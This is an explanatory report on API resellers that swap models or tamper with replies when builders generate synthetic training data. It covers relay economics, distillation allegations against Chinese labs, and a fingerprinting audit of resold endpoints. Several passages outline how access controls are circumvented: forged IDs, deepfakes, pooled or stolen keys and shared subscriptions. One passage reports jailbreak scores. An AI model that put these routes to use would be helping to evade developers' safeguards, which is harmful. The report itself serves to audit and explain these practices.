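# Model substitution and output tampering by API resellers in synthetic data generation

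## How a reseller comes between a dataset builder and a model

Synthetic training data is text written by one language model and used to train another. The model that writes it usually runs on someone else's computers, and the dataset builder reaches it through an API (application programming interface), a service that receives requests from a program over the internet and sends back replies. Some builders have an account with the company that made the model. Others buy access from a reseller, a third party that forwards their requests through its own accounts and returns the replies. In China, these resellers are called transfer stations; English-language papers call them relays, routers or gateways.

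A reseller can serve a different model from the one the customer requested and paid for (model substitution). It can also change the request before it reaches the model, or the reply before it reaches the customer (output tampering). Someone asking for a recipe may never notice or care, but the stakes are higher for a dataset builder because another model will learn from the replies.

### Teacher and student

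The teacher is the model whose outputs fill the dataset, and the student is the model that trains on them. *SERA* (2026), a paper on coding agents, describes the usual arrangement, in which a strong teacher solves tasks constructed by a program and a smaller student trains on the record of those solutions. Generation and training are separate steps, so a team can optimise each independently. According to the paper, the teacher's ability largely caps the student's, which is a good reason to pay for a strong teacher.

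A builder who wants a small model that answers general questions might start with 100,000 questions and order the answers from a specific large model, called the teacher. A program sends each question to the teacher and saves the answer beside it. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026), a study of the energy that such pipelines use, followed a similar process with existing datasets. It kept the prompts, discarded the original answers and had the teacher write new ones under one fixed set of settings. It did this once per dataset and reused the results to train smaller models, called students, of several sizes. Reuse saves money, but any fault in that single pass reaches every student trained on the file.

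During training the student reads a question $x$, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make the teacher's answer more probable. The answer is a sequence of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the quantity that training drives down is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the student assigns to the next token of the answer, given the question and the answer so far. The formula has no term for who wrote $y$, so the student fits the answer just as closely if a weaker model wrote it or somebody edited it afterwards.

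### One request, out and back

The builder's program sends each question to an address, along with a key, a secret string that identifies the account to charge. The full address for requests for a named model is called an endpoint. Programmers usually set the first part of it, the base address, once at the top of the program, and every request then uses it.

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for a request format that many other services also accept, describes a request that contains the model's name, a list of messages and settings. For this dataset, the messages would hold a system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message, such as "answer accurately, in at most two paragraphs") and a user message, such as "why do leaves turn red in autumn?". Temperature controls how random the wording is, reasoning effort controls how much a reasoning model works through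 before it answers, and another setting limits length.

The reply contains the answer, an identifier, the reason the model stopped writing, the name of the model, and the number of tokens in the prompt and in the answer, which the customer pays for. Once the program has stored 100,000 answers, the builder has a dataset and will most likely describe it by the model name that came back with every reply. That name is ordinary text, and on a direct connection only the developer could have filled it in.

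To move this job to a reseller, a customer changes the base address and replaces the developer's key with the reseller's. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that the customer's program needs no other changes. Reputable companies deliberately made switching this easy. In its guide to using Claude models through OpenAI's software development kit, Anthropic asks the customer to change the base address, the key and the model name. OpenRouter, which offers hundreds of models through a single address, describes the same kit in its *Quickstart* as a "drop-in replacement" once it points to OpenRouter.

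A builder who switches from OpenAI to a reseller of OpenAI's models keeps the official model name in the program, whereas a switch to Anthropic shows up there because the builder has to name a Claude model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used this pattern to find resellers in public code. They looked for projects that had replaced a model developer's base address but kept the developer's name for the model.

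### What the reseller holds

When a request arrives at the new address, the reseller checks the customer's key, picks one of its own accounts with the model's developer, attaches that account's key and sends the request on. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a relay can keep the upstream keys to itself while it manages its own customer keys, usage limits and charges. The developer sees only a request from the reseller's account, and the builder sees only the reseller's reply. The builder cannot see what request reached the developer, or whether one did.

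Encryption does not close this gap. The builder's program connects over TLS (transport layer security, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser), which stops outsiders from reading or altering what passes between the two ends of a connection. When the builder connects directly, those ends are the builder's program and the developer's server. With a reseller there are two connections, one from the program to the reseller and another from the reseller to the developer. The reseller decrypts each request and reply before passing it on, so it can read and edit the full text of both.

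Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, contrast the reseller with a classic eavesdropper, who must break a cipher, forge a certificate or hijack a network route to get between the builder and the model. A reseller needs none of these, because the builder chooses to connect to its address and so lets it decrypt the traffic. TLS secures each connection separately, so the builder can verify that a reply came from the reseller, but not where the reseller got it. Encrypting the whole message end to end between builder and developer would fix that, but the reseller has to read some fields, such as the model name, to know where to forward the request. Resellers can also buy from other resellers. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, point out that with several intermediaries in a row, a reply may reveal a fault without showing which of them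 caused it.

The builder also cannot use the reseller's records to verify which model answered. Wang and Tian (2026) observe in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* that the operator who chooses the provider, model and endpoint also writes the logs of those choices and the usage records behind the bill. An invoice for 100,000 answers from the named model is therefore only the reseller's own claim that the model produced them.

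### Kinds of access

Plain-text access is common to almost every intermediary, including respectable ones, so it cannot by itself mark out the risky ones. Zhang and colleagues sort services by who holds the account and whether anyone outside can find out where the requests go. Their criteria separate five routes to the same model:

| Channel | Who answers at the address | Whose account pays for the model | Where requests go |
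|---|---|---|---|
| Official endpoint | The model's developer | The builder's | Straight to the developer |
| Documented cloud channel | A cloud company, as with Azure OpenAI or Amazon Bedrock | The builder's, with the cloud company | Publicly documented |
| Disclosed aggregator | An intermediary such as OpenRouter | Normally the aggregator's | Published providers and routing rules |
| Self-hosted gateway | The builder's own server | The builder's | Wherever the builder sets |
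| Shadow API | A reseller | The reseller's | Undocumented |

Zhang and colleagues define a shadow API as a service that gives indirect access to a leading proprietary model through an intermediary and bypasses the developer's regional restrictions. (OpenAI, for instance, does not offer direct access in China or Russia.) To qualify, the service must also sell access on keys or credits that it issues itself, and it must not publish its upstream route. Such services also tend to have other features, such as an individual operator with no company registration, missing terms of service, or payment into a personal Alipay or WeChat account. These features affect whether a cheated customer would have anyone to pursue. None of the criteria concerns the quality of the answers, so a shadow API may forward every request faithfully, but its customers have no documented way to know whether it does.

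The distinction between a shadow API and a disclosed aggregator is less clear than the table suggests. Zhang and colleagues list the user's own upstream key as a mark of documented channels, but an ordinary OpenRouter customer holds an OpenRouter key, and supplying a provider's key is optional. OpenRouter still differs from a shadow API because it discloses how it routes requests. Its *Provider Routing* explains how the service chooses among providers and how customers can specify which ones are permitted, put them in order, exclude some, or turn off fallbacks to a backup. One setting restricts requests to models that allow distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

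A careful builder would use several of these. By default, OpenRouter spreads requests over whichever providers score well on price, speed and reliability at that moment, so if several companies host a model, the 100,000 answers could come from more than one of them. The service also offers aliases that always point to the newest model in a family, and a long job that used one could switch to a different teacher model halfway. OpenRouter documents all this, so the builder can plan around it, but must still trust OpenRouter to do what it says. The encrypted connection ends at the aggregator, just as it would at a shadow API, but here a known company has said publicly what it does with the text.

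Gateway programs such as the open-source OneAPI put many providers behind one address. A builder who runs one on a private server with their own API key adds no new party between themselves and the provider. Resellers run the same software, so a customer cannot tell from the program's name whether a reseller is involved. That depends on who operates the gateway and whose keys it uses.

### Three places to interfere

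Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, use a piece of notation that makes the possibilities easy to lay out. They treat a model as a random process and write

$$u \sim E_v(p, \theta),$$

where $v$ is the version of the model, $p$ the prompt, $\theta$ the settings, and $u$ the answer that comes out. The builder has specified $v$, $p$ and $\theta$ and expects to receive $u$. A reseller can put something else in any of these positions.

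If the reseller changes $v$, a different model runs. For example, the reseller sends the question about autumn leaves to a cheaper model and puts the name of the model the builder ordered in the reply. The builder then attributes a competent paragraph about leaf pigments to the wrong model. The reseller could do this to all 100,000 questions or to a fraction of them.

If the reseller changes the prompt $p$ or the settings $\theta$, the named model runs but answers a different request. The reseller might add a line to the system prompt that asks for short answers, which saves it tokens, or one that asks the model to speak well of some company. It might also drop the builder's own instructions or turn down the reasoning effort. Wu and colleagues put altered settings in the same class as a swapped model. It is useful for a dataset builder to distinguish the two, because when only the request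 is altered, the data is still labeled with the correct model even though the description of how it was generated is wrong.

The last position is $u$ itself. After the right model answers the right question, the reseller rewrites a sentence, cuts the answer off, or replaces it with a stored answer to someone else's similar question. It can also alter the token counts and the model name, since these are fields in the same reply.

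Many such changes are innocent. Wu and colleagues count format conversion, caching and fallbacks that the customer has accepted as normal operation. Even a developer's own service may not run a request exactly as the customer wrote it. In its guide, as it stood in October 2025, Anthropic warned that its layer for OpenAI-style requests gathered all system messages into one at the start, capped the temperature at 1 and ignored any requested reasoning effort. A builder who read the guide could allow for these changes, but if a reseller made them silently, the builder would have a wrong account of the data and no way to correct it.

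### The claim behind each row

A reseller puts provenance, the link between a named model and an output, in doubt. Zhang and colleagues define "model provenance integrity" as the requirement that an endpoint sold as access to a named model serves requests with that model. In the notation above, this protects $v$. A dataset needs more than that, because a reseller could satisfy the definition by sending every question to the genuine model and still insert an instruction beforehand or edit the answers afterwards. Luo and colleagues ask whether the content that reached the customer is the content the model produced. They are concerned with software agents, which run an altered command at once, whereas an altered answer in a training file has no effect until a student model is trained on it, and the reseller may have closed by then.

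Each of the builder's 100,000 rows is supposed to contain a particular model's unchanged answer to a particular prompt under particular settings. A builder who connects directly to the provider has reason to believe this without checking, because nobody stands in between. Xie and colleagues write that a reseller's customer cannot tell from outside whether a reply is the provider's exact response or a substitute. Sending the same prompt to the official endpoint does not settle the question for any single row, because the genuine model's wording varies from run to run.

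## Why resold access is cheap and who builds data with it

Dataset builders accept this uncertainty mainly because the developer refuses to sell to them or because a reseller charges far less. The fullest public account of the trade is Zilan Qian's (2026) investigation for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, drew on developers' public discussions, desk research and informal conversations. DeepLearning.AI, which summarized her findings in *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, cautions that they rest largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence. Since then, a network scan and a threat report from Anthropic have supported some of her findings.

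### From blocked customers to pooled accounts

Qian uses Anthropic as her example because it has the strictest regional blocks. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and opening an account requires a phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address. Since September 2025 it has also refused to serve any entity more than half owned by companies from unsupported regions, so a Chinese firm can no longer buy through a foreign subsidiary. In April 2026 it began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie.

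Businesses now sell ways around each of these barriers. Account merchants register accounts in bulk or acquire existing ones. Other suppliers rent out foreign phone numbers for the sign-up check, provide payment cards, or get past the identity check with forged documents and deepfakes. Qian also describes agents who recruit people in poorer countries to complete the identity check in person. She bases this on informal conversations and on a precedent from another market, where merchants collected iris scans in Cambodia and Kenya for Worldcoin, an identity project, and sold them for under $30.

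The relay connects customers to these accounts. It runs a server outside China, spreads requests over its pool, replaces accounts as Anthropic bans them, and takes payment in yuan. Its customers include individual developers, companies, application makers, and secondary resellers who buy in bulk and sell on through Taobao, the Chinese shopping site. Almost nobody runs the whole chain, so when Anthropic bans one operator, the account merchants and customers remain, and a replacement can open within hours. A dataset builder who buys from a Taobao shop may also be dealing with a seller who knows no more than they do about which model is answering.

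Measurements by Team Cymru, a network-security company, are consistent with this account. *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region bans* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the company's researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and that the count later passed 80,000. The count is of servers, and one operator can run many of them. Most of the relays ran sub2api, an open-source program, or its predecessor. The sub2api page lists 26 commercial sponsors, which come from several layers of Qian's supply chain. Fifteen sell access to models through relays, seven sell residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from home connections, and two sell accounts.

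### What the discount is worth

Qian says a relay usually charges 1 yuan (roughly 14 cents) for tokens that would cost $1 from the developer, and she puts the discount at 70 to 90 percent.

For a dataset of $N$ examples, each with $a$ input tokens and $b$ output tokens, the official cost is

$$C = \frac{N\,(a\,p_{\text{in}} + b\,p_{\text{out}})}{10^6},$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per million tokens. Suppose the builder wants 100,000 examples of 500 input and 1,000 output tokens, and the developer charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. (These are illustrative prices and not a current quotation. Real ones differ by model and change often.) The job uses 50 million input tokens, which cost $250, and 100 million output tokens, which cost $2,500. The total is $2,750 at the official rate and $275 at a tenth of it.

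Some relays advertise even lower prices. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026), a post on a security vendor's blog, ranks relays by listed price, and the cheapest has a median discount of 97.8 percent. At that discount, the same job would cost about $60. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. The post converts this to 13 cents per dollar of credit, but the correct figure is 0.13 yuan, or about two cents. These advertised prices do not show that a customer received what was advertised.

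### Where the discount comes from

Chinese developers call the business "one fish, three meals". According to Qian, a relay can earn money from cheaply obtained access, from swapped models and inflated token counts, and from its customers' logs. The evidence for these three sources of income varies widely.

Free credits are the simplest source. Anthropic gives a new API account $5, and merchants open accounts in bulk to collect it. At the prices above, the 100,000-example job would use up the credits of 550 accounts. *倒卖Token，隐秘的中转站生意有多暴利*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes a similar practice with developers' allowances for start-ups, which can last for months. Team Cymru also concluded that account sellers exploit promotional offers, so the evidence goes beyond market talk, but nobody has measured what share of resold access comes from this source.

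Shared subscriptions could supply much more. Anthropic's Max plan costs a flat $200 a month, while the same usage through the API would cost far more. A relay divides one plan among several customers and gives each an hourly quota; 华尔街见闻 describes accounts split among 20 people. To sell at a tenth of the official API price without a loss, the relay needs each plan to yield at least $2,000 of usage a month, valued at API prices. The anonymous article *Half the ‘AI APIs’ You’re Buying Are Lying to You* (gogoduck912, 2026) puts the yield at thousands of dollars but gives no source.

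Later evidence suggests that this trade continued after January 2026, when the same writer says Anthropic all but ended it by adding a check that its own client program was genuine. Of the first 10,867 relays that Team Cymru confirmed, 9,456 ran sub2api, whose latest version includes a layer that turns subscriptions into API access. A relay can run sub2api without that feature, so the figure does not measure subscription sharing, but it is hard to reconcile with the trade having nearly ended.

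Relays also profit from discounts meant for particular buyers. Qian lists corporate and educational discounts, along with unused quota that account holders sell. 华尔街见闻 reports that authorised agents buy access wholesale and resell it below the retail price, and that employees of large technology companies connect their employer's cheap or unlimited key to a private relay. Both Chinese accounts rely on people who know the trade for these claims, and neither gives volumes.

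There is firmer evidence of theft. Qian reports that accounts opened with stolen or fraudulent credit cards enter the pools at almost no cost, though she could not establish how common they are. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that criminal groups steal API keys and login sessions from the company's customers and sell them through brokers, often to reseller networks that use each one until it runs out. Owners had left many of the keys exposed in public code, mobile apps and websites. A stolen key lets a reseller charge less without changing the model, so a very low price does not by itself show that the answers are fake.

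Model swapping is also well documented. In Qian's example, a customer orders Opus, Anthropic's expensive model, and gets the cheaper Sonnet or Haiku, or a Chinese model such as GLM or Qwen. Zhang and colleagues found such swaps when they tested shadow APIs. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised discounted Claude access and silently sent the traffic to another model. The group's software also stole customers' Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers.

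A relay can also advertise a low price per token and recover the money by charging for more tokens. If it doubles the count, a 90 percent discount shrinks to 80 percent. Some excess charges are not deliberate. Developers charge much less for text that they have recently processed and still hold in a cache, but a relay that keeps switching accounts loses the cache, and the customer pays full price for the same text again. Qian found no clear way for an outsider to distinguish this from deliberate overcharging. Losing the cache would hardly affect a builder who sends short, unrelated questions, but it matters more to one who records coding agents, because an agent may resend a long history at every step.

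The remaining source is the sale of logs. Several Chinese developers have said that cheap access only brings in customers and that the profit comes from selling the logs. Qian finds this persuasive and argues that resellers could not charge 10 percent of the official price, or even 5, without this income. The low prices are compatible with log sales but are not evidence of them, because a subscription that yields more than $2,000 of usage covers its cost at a tenth of the official price, and a stolen key costs even less.

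### Generating data through a relay

A builder can get training data from a relay by sending prompts through it and keeping the answers, or by buying the relay's records of what its ordinary customers sent and received. The builder chooses the prompts and the teacher model only in the first case.

The most specific evidence about who generates data through relays concerns large companies. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic wrote that labs get access through commercial services that resell Claude and other models. It said one such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same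 time and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers.

Anthropic identified the labs from IP addresses, request metadata and technical infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. It also found that the timing of MiniMax's requests matched the lab's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Only Anthropic can see all of this traffic, so its account is well informed but difficult to check. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with these labs and uses the same post to argue for controls on chip exports to China.

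In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three labs accused in February. According to the agencies, these companies took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. They reached the models through ordinary APIs, cloud providers, aggregators and transfer stations, and switched automatically to another route when a model's developer blocked one. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

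The advisory confirms that the US government regards transfer stations as a working route to training data, but some of its details appear inconsistent. According to the advisory, DeepSeek extracted data for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025. But the list of source models for that period includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies also note that R1 was released in early 2025. Either the dates are wrong or the list combines several campaigns.

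China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day, saying they had no basis in fact or law. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called distillation a common and neutral technique and said that US companies had distilled Chinese models on a large scale. A fuller Chinese text, Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), adds the spokesperson's complaint that some US AI companies abuse their market position by writing broad regional limits on access into their user agreements. The ministry's reply does not address the use of relays.

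Anthropic added four companies in its September threat report. The Korean columnist 안 (2026), in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, summarises that part and discloses that he is a business partner of MiniMax, one of the companies accused. By his summary, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had used a new method, secretly forwarding their customers' questions to Claude. Users of Moonshot's Kimi thought they were getting Kimi's answers, but the answers came from Claude Opus. Moonshot forwarded more than 23 million exchanges in three months, and DeepSeek forwarded 12.1 million in two weeks of July.

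This is model substitution with the usual motive reversed, since the customer receives a stronger model than the one named and the company keeps the answer as training data. Real questions also suit this purpose better than invented ones because they are more varied and harder for a developer to distinguish from normal traffic. 안 cites a report in The Information that China's internet regulator questioned all seven companies after Anthropic's report, then focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot. He suspects the regulator was worried about Chinese police and surveillance data reaching American servers. If so, at least one part of the Chinese government took the allegations more seriously than the commerce ministry's reply suggests.

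Network traffic alone is not enough to determine what relays are used for. Team Cymru found 17 relays that sent traffic straight to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 GB and downloading about 1.4 GB over eight days. Markovic writes that this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but that the researchers could not confirm distillation because they could not read the prompts. The relays uploaded about 58 times as much as they downloaded, unlike the 100,000-example job, in which the answers are twice as long as the questions. Coding agents that resend long histories could produce this ratio, whether somebody was collecting their output for training or just writing software.

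The campaigns also mean that a small builder may not get normal output even from an honest relay. Anthropic treats high volume, repetitive structure and a narrow range of tasks as signs of distillation, and an ordinary dataset job has all of these. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation, and Anthropic said in February that it was developing ways to make outputs less useful for such distillation without harming legitimate customers. A builder who shares a relay's accounts with a suspected lab could therefore receive altered answers from the model's developer, even if the relay forwarded everything faithfully. The advice is not evidence that any developer has done this.

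### Customers' logs as a product

A relay can keep a copy of everything it forwards for little more than the cost of storage. The logs of coding agents are especially valuable because they contain real engineering problems, the surrounding code, the model's successive attempts and, often, a sign of which attempt the customer accepted. A lab could train on them directly. Markovic reports that the sub2api program has a prompt-audit feature, but a relay that can inspect prompts does not necessarily sell them.

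Qian found developers who said that relays sold logs, but she could not verify whether relays did so systematically or who bought the logs. Elsewhere in her article she writes that the data "demonstrably enters downstream markets", which goes further than her evidence. The DeepLearning.AI summary also states as fact that relays sell their logs.

Anthropic's September report, as summarised by 안, alleged that the Chinese company SenseTime bought records of conversations with Claude from a data vendor and used them for distillation. The conversations came from users of a relay service, and the seller had stored them. Anthropic also alleged that MiniMax ran its own relay through a separate company that did not disclose the connection. That relay sold only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Such an operator could collect the logs itself and would not need a data vendor. Log sales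 had previously been a rumour. The SenseTime case is a specific allegation by the developer whose model was involved, but one case does not show how common such sales are.

A buyer of logs knows even less about the teacher than a relay user does. The buyer did not write the prompts, cannot repeat the requests under the same conditions, and knows the models only by the names in the file. If the relay had served a cheap model in place of Opus and kept the Opus label, that label could pass into the dataset. A seller would have little reason to correct it, since Opus outputs are worth more.

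Some public datasets may also have been built with resold access, but the evidence is much weaker. Qian found several collections of reasoning outputs from Claude Opus 4.6 on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets, with no clear account of their source. The makers could have used a relay, bought logs, or paid Anthropic directly without saying so. The missing information makes the data hard to verify, but it does not show that a reseller was involved.

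### Researchers and small builders

There is little evidence about ordinary dataset builders. Zhang and colleagues identified 187 papers that used shadow APIs, so researchers do buy from relays, but those papers did not necessarily use them to build training sets. Qian does not identify a published dataset whose maker names a relay as the source. A lack of such statements would prove little, because the large US developers prohibit customers from using outputs to train competing models, and their regional rules exclude many of the relays' customers. A builder who disclosed using a relay could therefore be admitting to a breach of the terms. That small teams build data this way is an inference from their access to relays, their strong reasons to use them, and the ease of switching to one.

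Those reasons are mostly practical. Qian lists professors, students, technology workers and hobbyists among the relays' customers, and most of them are not trying to copy a leading model. A researcher in China who wants to compare a new method with Claude cannot buy access from Anthropic at any price, even if they are honest about the purpose. Anthropic gives national security as its reason for the block, but the rule applies to literature students as well as military contractors.

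Cost matters even where access is possible. Qian describes Chinese AI research as short of capital at every level, from leading labs to individuals. A student may be able to afford an experiment at $275 but not at $2,750, particularly if the first dataset turns out badly and the student has to generate it again. Relays are also convenient. 华尔街见闻 points out that they let light users pay a small amount once, in their own currency, and use many models without maintaining several subscriptions.

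There is also a principled case for wider access. DeepLearning.AI argues that distillation is a valuable technique that developers everywhere should be able to use, and that restrictions can hurt legitimate researchers without stopping determined evaders. It also reports the charge that Anthropic is being hypocritical, since AI companies train their own models on copyrighted work and claim fair use. But it rejects fraud as a way to get access. Its argument is about whether model developers should sell to these customers, and doesn't help a builder find out what a relay has put in the dataset.

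Some Chinese developers have responded to the privacy risk by running their own relays for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, and publishing instructions for setting them up. The regional ban still applies to them, and they have to find an account and pay for it without the discount that makes resellers attractive.

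## What counts as model substitution, and where audits have found it

Model substitution occurs when a reseller answers with a different model from the one the customer requested. An odd answer isn't enough to show substitution, because the requested model may be running under different settings, or its developer may have changed it without an announcement.

### Drawing the line

In the notation $u \sim E_v(p, \theta)$, the customer names a model $v$ and expects the answer $u$ to come from it. Let $S_t(v)$ be the set of weights that the developer offers under that name at time $t$ (weights are the learned numbers that make up a model). A reseller substitutes the model on a request when

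$$u \sim E_{v'}(p, \theta) \quad \text{with} \quad v' \notin S_t(v),$$

and has not told the customer that $v'$ might answer. The definition applies to each request separately, so a reseller can substitute on some rows of a dataset and not on others. Motive, price and quality play no part in it.

Serving a smaller model from the same family, such as Haiku in place of Opus, is clearly substitution, but so is serving a larger one. Zhang and colleagues tested an endpoint that a reseller sold as GPT-5-mini, and its answers looked like those of the full GPT-5. Someone who only wanted good answers would have little reason to object, but a builder who wanted to compare students of the two models might have trained both on answers from GPT-5.

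Quantized copies are harder to classify. Quantization rounds each weight to fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, which makes a model cheaper to run. Resellers don't have the weights of GPT-5 or Claude, so the problem arises with open-weight models, which anyone can download and host. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a paper on auditing gateways, calls quantization a "same-weights cheat". But rounding does change the weights, and *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* groups quantized copies with fine-tuned ones because either can harm performance and safety. Under the definition above, an undisclosed 4-bit copy of a 16-bit model is a substitute unless the developer also released a 4-bit version under the same name.

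An auditor may not be able to detect the difference anyway. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, the audit detected 4-bit copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on every set of test prompts, but with smaller models the result depended on the prompts. One apparent signal disappeared once the experimenters controlled for the length of the answers. The audit did not flag small changes in temperature, which do not alter the weights.

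Whether a newer version counts as a substitute depends on the name the customer ordered. Developers often offer dated names, which always refer to one version, and general names, which move to newer versions as OpenRouter's aliases do. A customer who orders a dated version and gets its successor has received a substitute, even if the successor is better. With a general name, $S_t(v)$ changes whenever the developer moves the name to another version, and a reseller who makes the same change has done nothing wrong.

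A reseller can also serve the right model but limit how much it reasons. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model family, describes a "thinking budget" that caps the number of tokens a model can use to reason before it answers. Larger budgets made the models much more accurate on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Lowering the budget changes $\theta$ but not $v$, so it is tampering rather than substitution, though it can do as much damage as using a weaker model.

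The line between substitution and tampering is harder to draw for DeepSeek, which sells reasoning under a separate name. DeepSeek-Reasoner works through a problem before answering, and DeepSeek-Chat answers directly. In late 2025 both names led to the same weights. Two resellers in the audit labelled them as DeepSeek V3.2 with and without thinking, and DeepSeek charged the same price for each. A reseller who answers a Reasoner request with Chat still cheats the customer, but does so by switching off a setting rather than changing the model. Zhang and colleagues count this as substitution. Under the stricter definition it is tampering, which lowers their total number of substitutions.

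Falling back to a backup model is not substitution if the customer has accepted it. A general notice in the documentation is enough to disclose the fallback honestly, but the dataset builder also needs the correct model name in each reply to know which rows the backup model wrote.

A developer's silent update falls outside the definition, because the developer decides what $S_t(v)$ contains. But an auditor who compares a reseller's answers from this month with official answers from last month can mistake such an update for substitution. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that official models may undergo undisclosed fine-tuning. In their later study of 20 relays, Wu and colleagues dealt with this problem by collecting fresh official answers for each round of tests. Silent updates also affect builders who buy directly from the developer.

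### Seventeen services found, three tested

Zhang and colleagues at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany ran their audit between September and December 2025 and published it in March 2026. They searched public code for swapped base addresses and found 17 shadow APIs, which 187 academic papers had used. They ranked the services by academic citations and GitHub stars. The most popular had more than 5,900 citations and 58,000 stars by December 6, 2025.

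Fifteen of the 17 services took payment through an individual rather than a company. A laboratory at a well-known Chinese university ran one of the services for internal use, and the service's catalogue listed the source of some models as unknown. Four had closed by the time the paper was written. The search could only find services whose customers publish code or papers, so it is better evidence of researchers' habits than of the market as a whole.

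The auditors then tested three of the services, called A, E and H. A ranked first for both citations and stars. E drew on more than 54 upstream suppliers and openly described some of its offerings as "reverse-engineered", "distilled" or degraded, so the auditors picked the ones labelled official. H was a registered company. On each service they tested eight models from the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families, for a total of 24 endpoints. They set the temperature to 0 where the endpoint allowed it, used medium reasoning effort, and ran each experiment three times.

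Press accounts often misreport CISPA's audit. SOCRadar, a security company, writes that substitution happens in nearly half of all calls across the 17 services CISPA tested, and AIGazine also says CISPA audited 17. CISPA identified 17 services but tested only three. "Nearly half" is the share of endpoints that failed an identity check (11 of 24), not the share of calls in which the model was substituted. Nobody knows what share of requests a different model answered, either at the three tested services or at the other 14.

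### The scores

The best-known result concerns Gemini-2.5-flash on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Google's own endpoint answered 83.82 percent correctly. Accuracy calculated from the published counts of right and wrong answers was 36.9 percent at A, 37.3 percent at E and 36.6 percent at H. The 47.21 in the paper's abstract is the gap at H in percentage points. On 571 legal questions, the same model's accuracy fell from about 77 percent to between 34 and 37 percent.

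Most other scores in these two fields moved much less. GPT-5-mini stayed within about 1.3 points of its official MedQA score at all three resellers and slightly exceeded it at two. DeepSeek-Chat lost about 10 points on the legal questions at A, but less than 4 on MedQA.

The auditors also sent disguised harmful requests and rated how harmful the answers were, with higher scores for worse answers. One technique, FlipAttack, scored 0.95 against the official Gemini-2.5-flash and about 0.82 against all three resellers' versions, so the resold model looked safer. With a different disguise, GPT-5-mini scored higher at reseller A (0.05) than at OpenAI (0.01). A student model trained on refusals collected from a reseller would therefore learn a different boundary between answering and refusing than the named model has.

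### What the fingerprints matched

To check identity directly, the auditors used LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the closest match among models it already knows. Every official endpoint matched its own name. The resellers' endpoints gave these results:

| Sold as | A | E | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | correct | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | correct |
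| GPT-5-mini | correct | correct | GPT-5 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | correct |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | correct | correct | correct |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | correct | correct | correct |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | correct | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | correct | DeepSeek-Chat |

That makes 11 wrong matches, or 45.83 percent. The paper reports that another three endpoints, or 12.5 percent, matched the right name but were unusually far from the official fingerprint. But by the paper's own threshold of 1.2 times the official distance, its published figures put five endpoints in this group.

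LLMmap was tested on three honest and three deceptive endpoints whose actual models were known, with 100 samples from each. The deceptive endpoints served GLM-4-9B as GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-flash as Gemini-2.0-flash, and DeepSeek-Chat as DeepSeek-Reasoner. LLMmap was right 96 percent of the time. It raised a false alarm on 3 percent of the honest samples and missed 5 percent of the deceptive ones. At a 3 percent false alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one false alarm on average, so random error does not explain 11 alarms.

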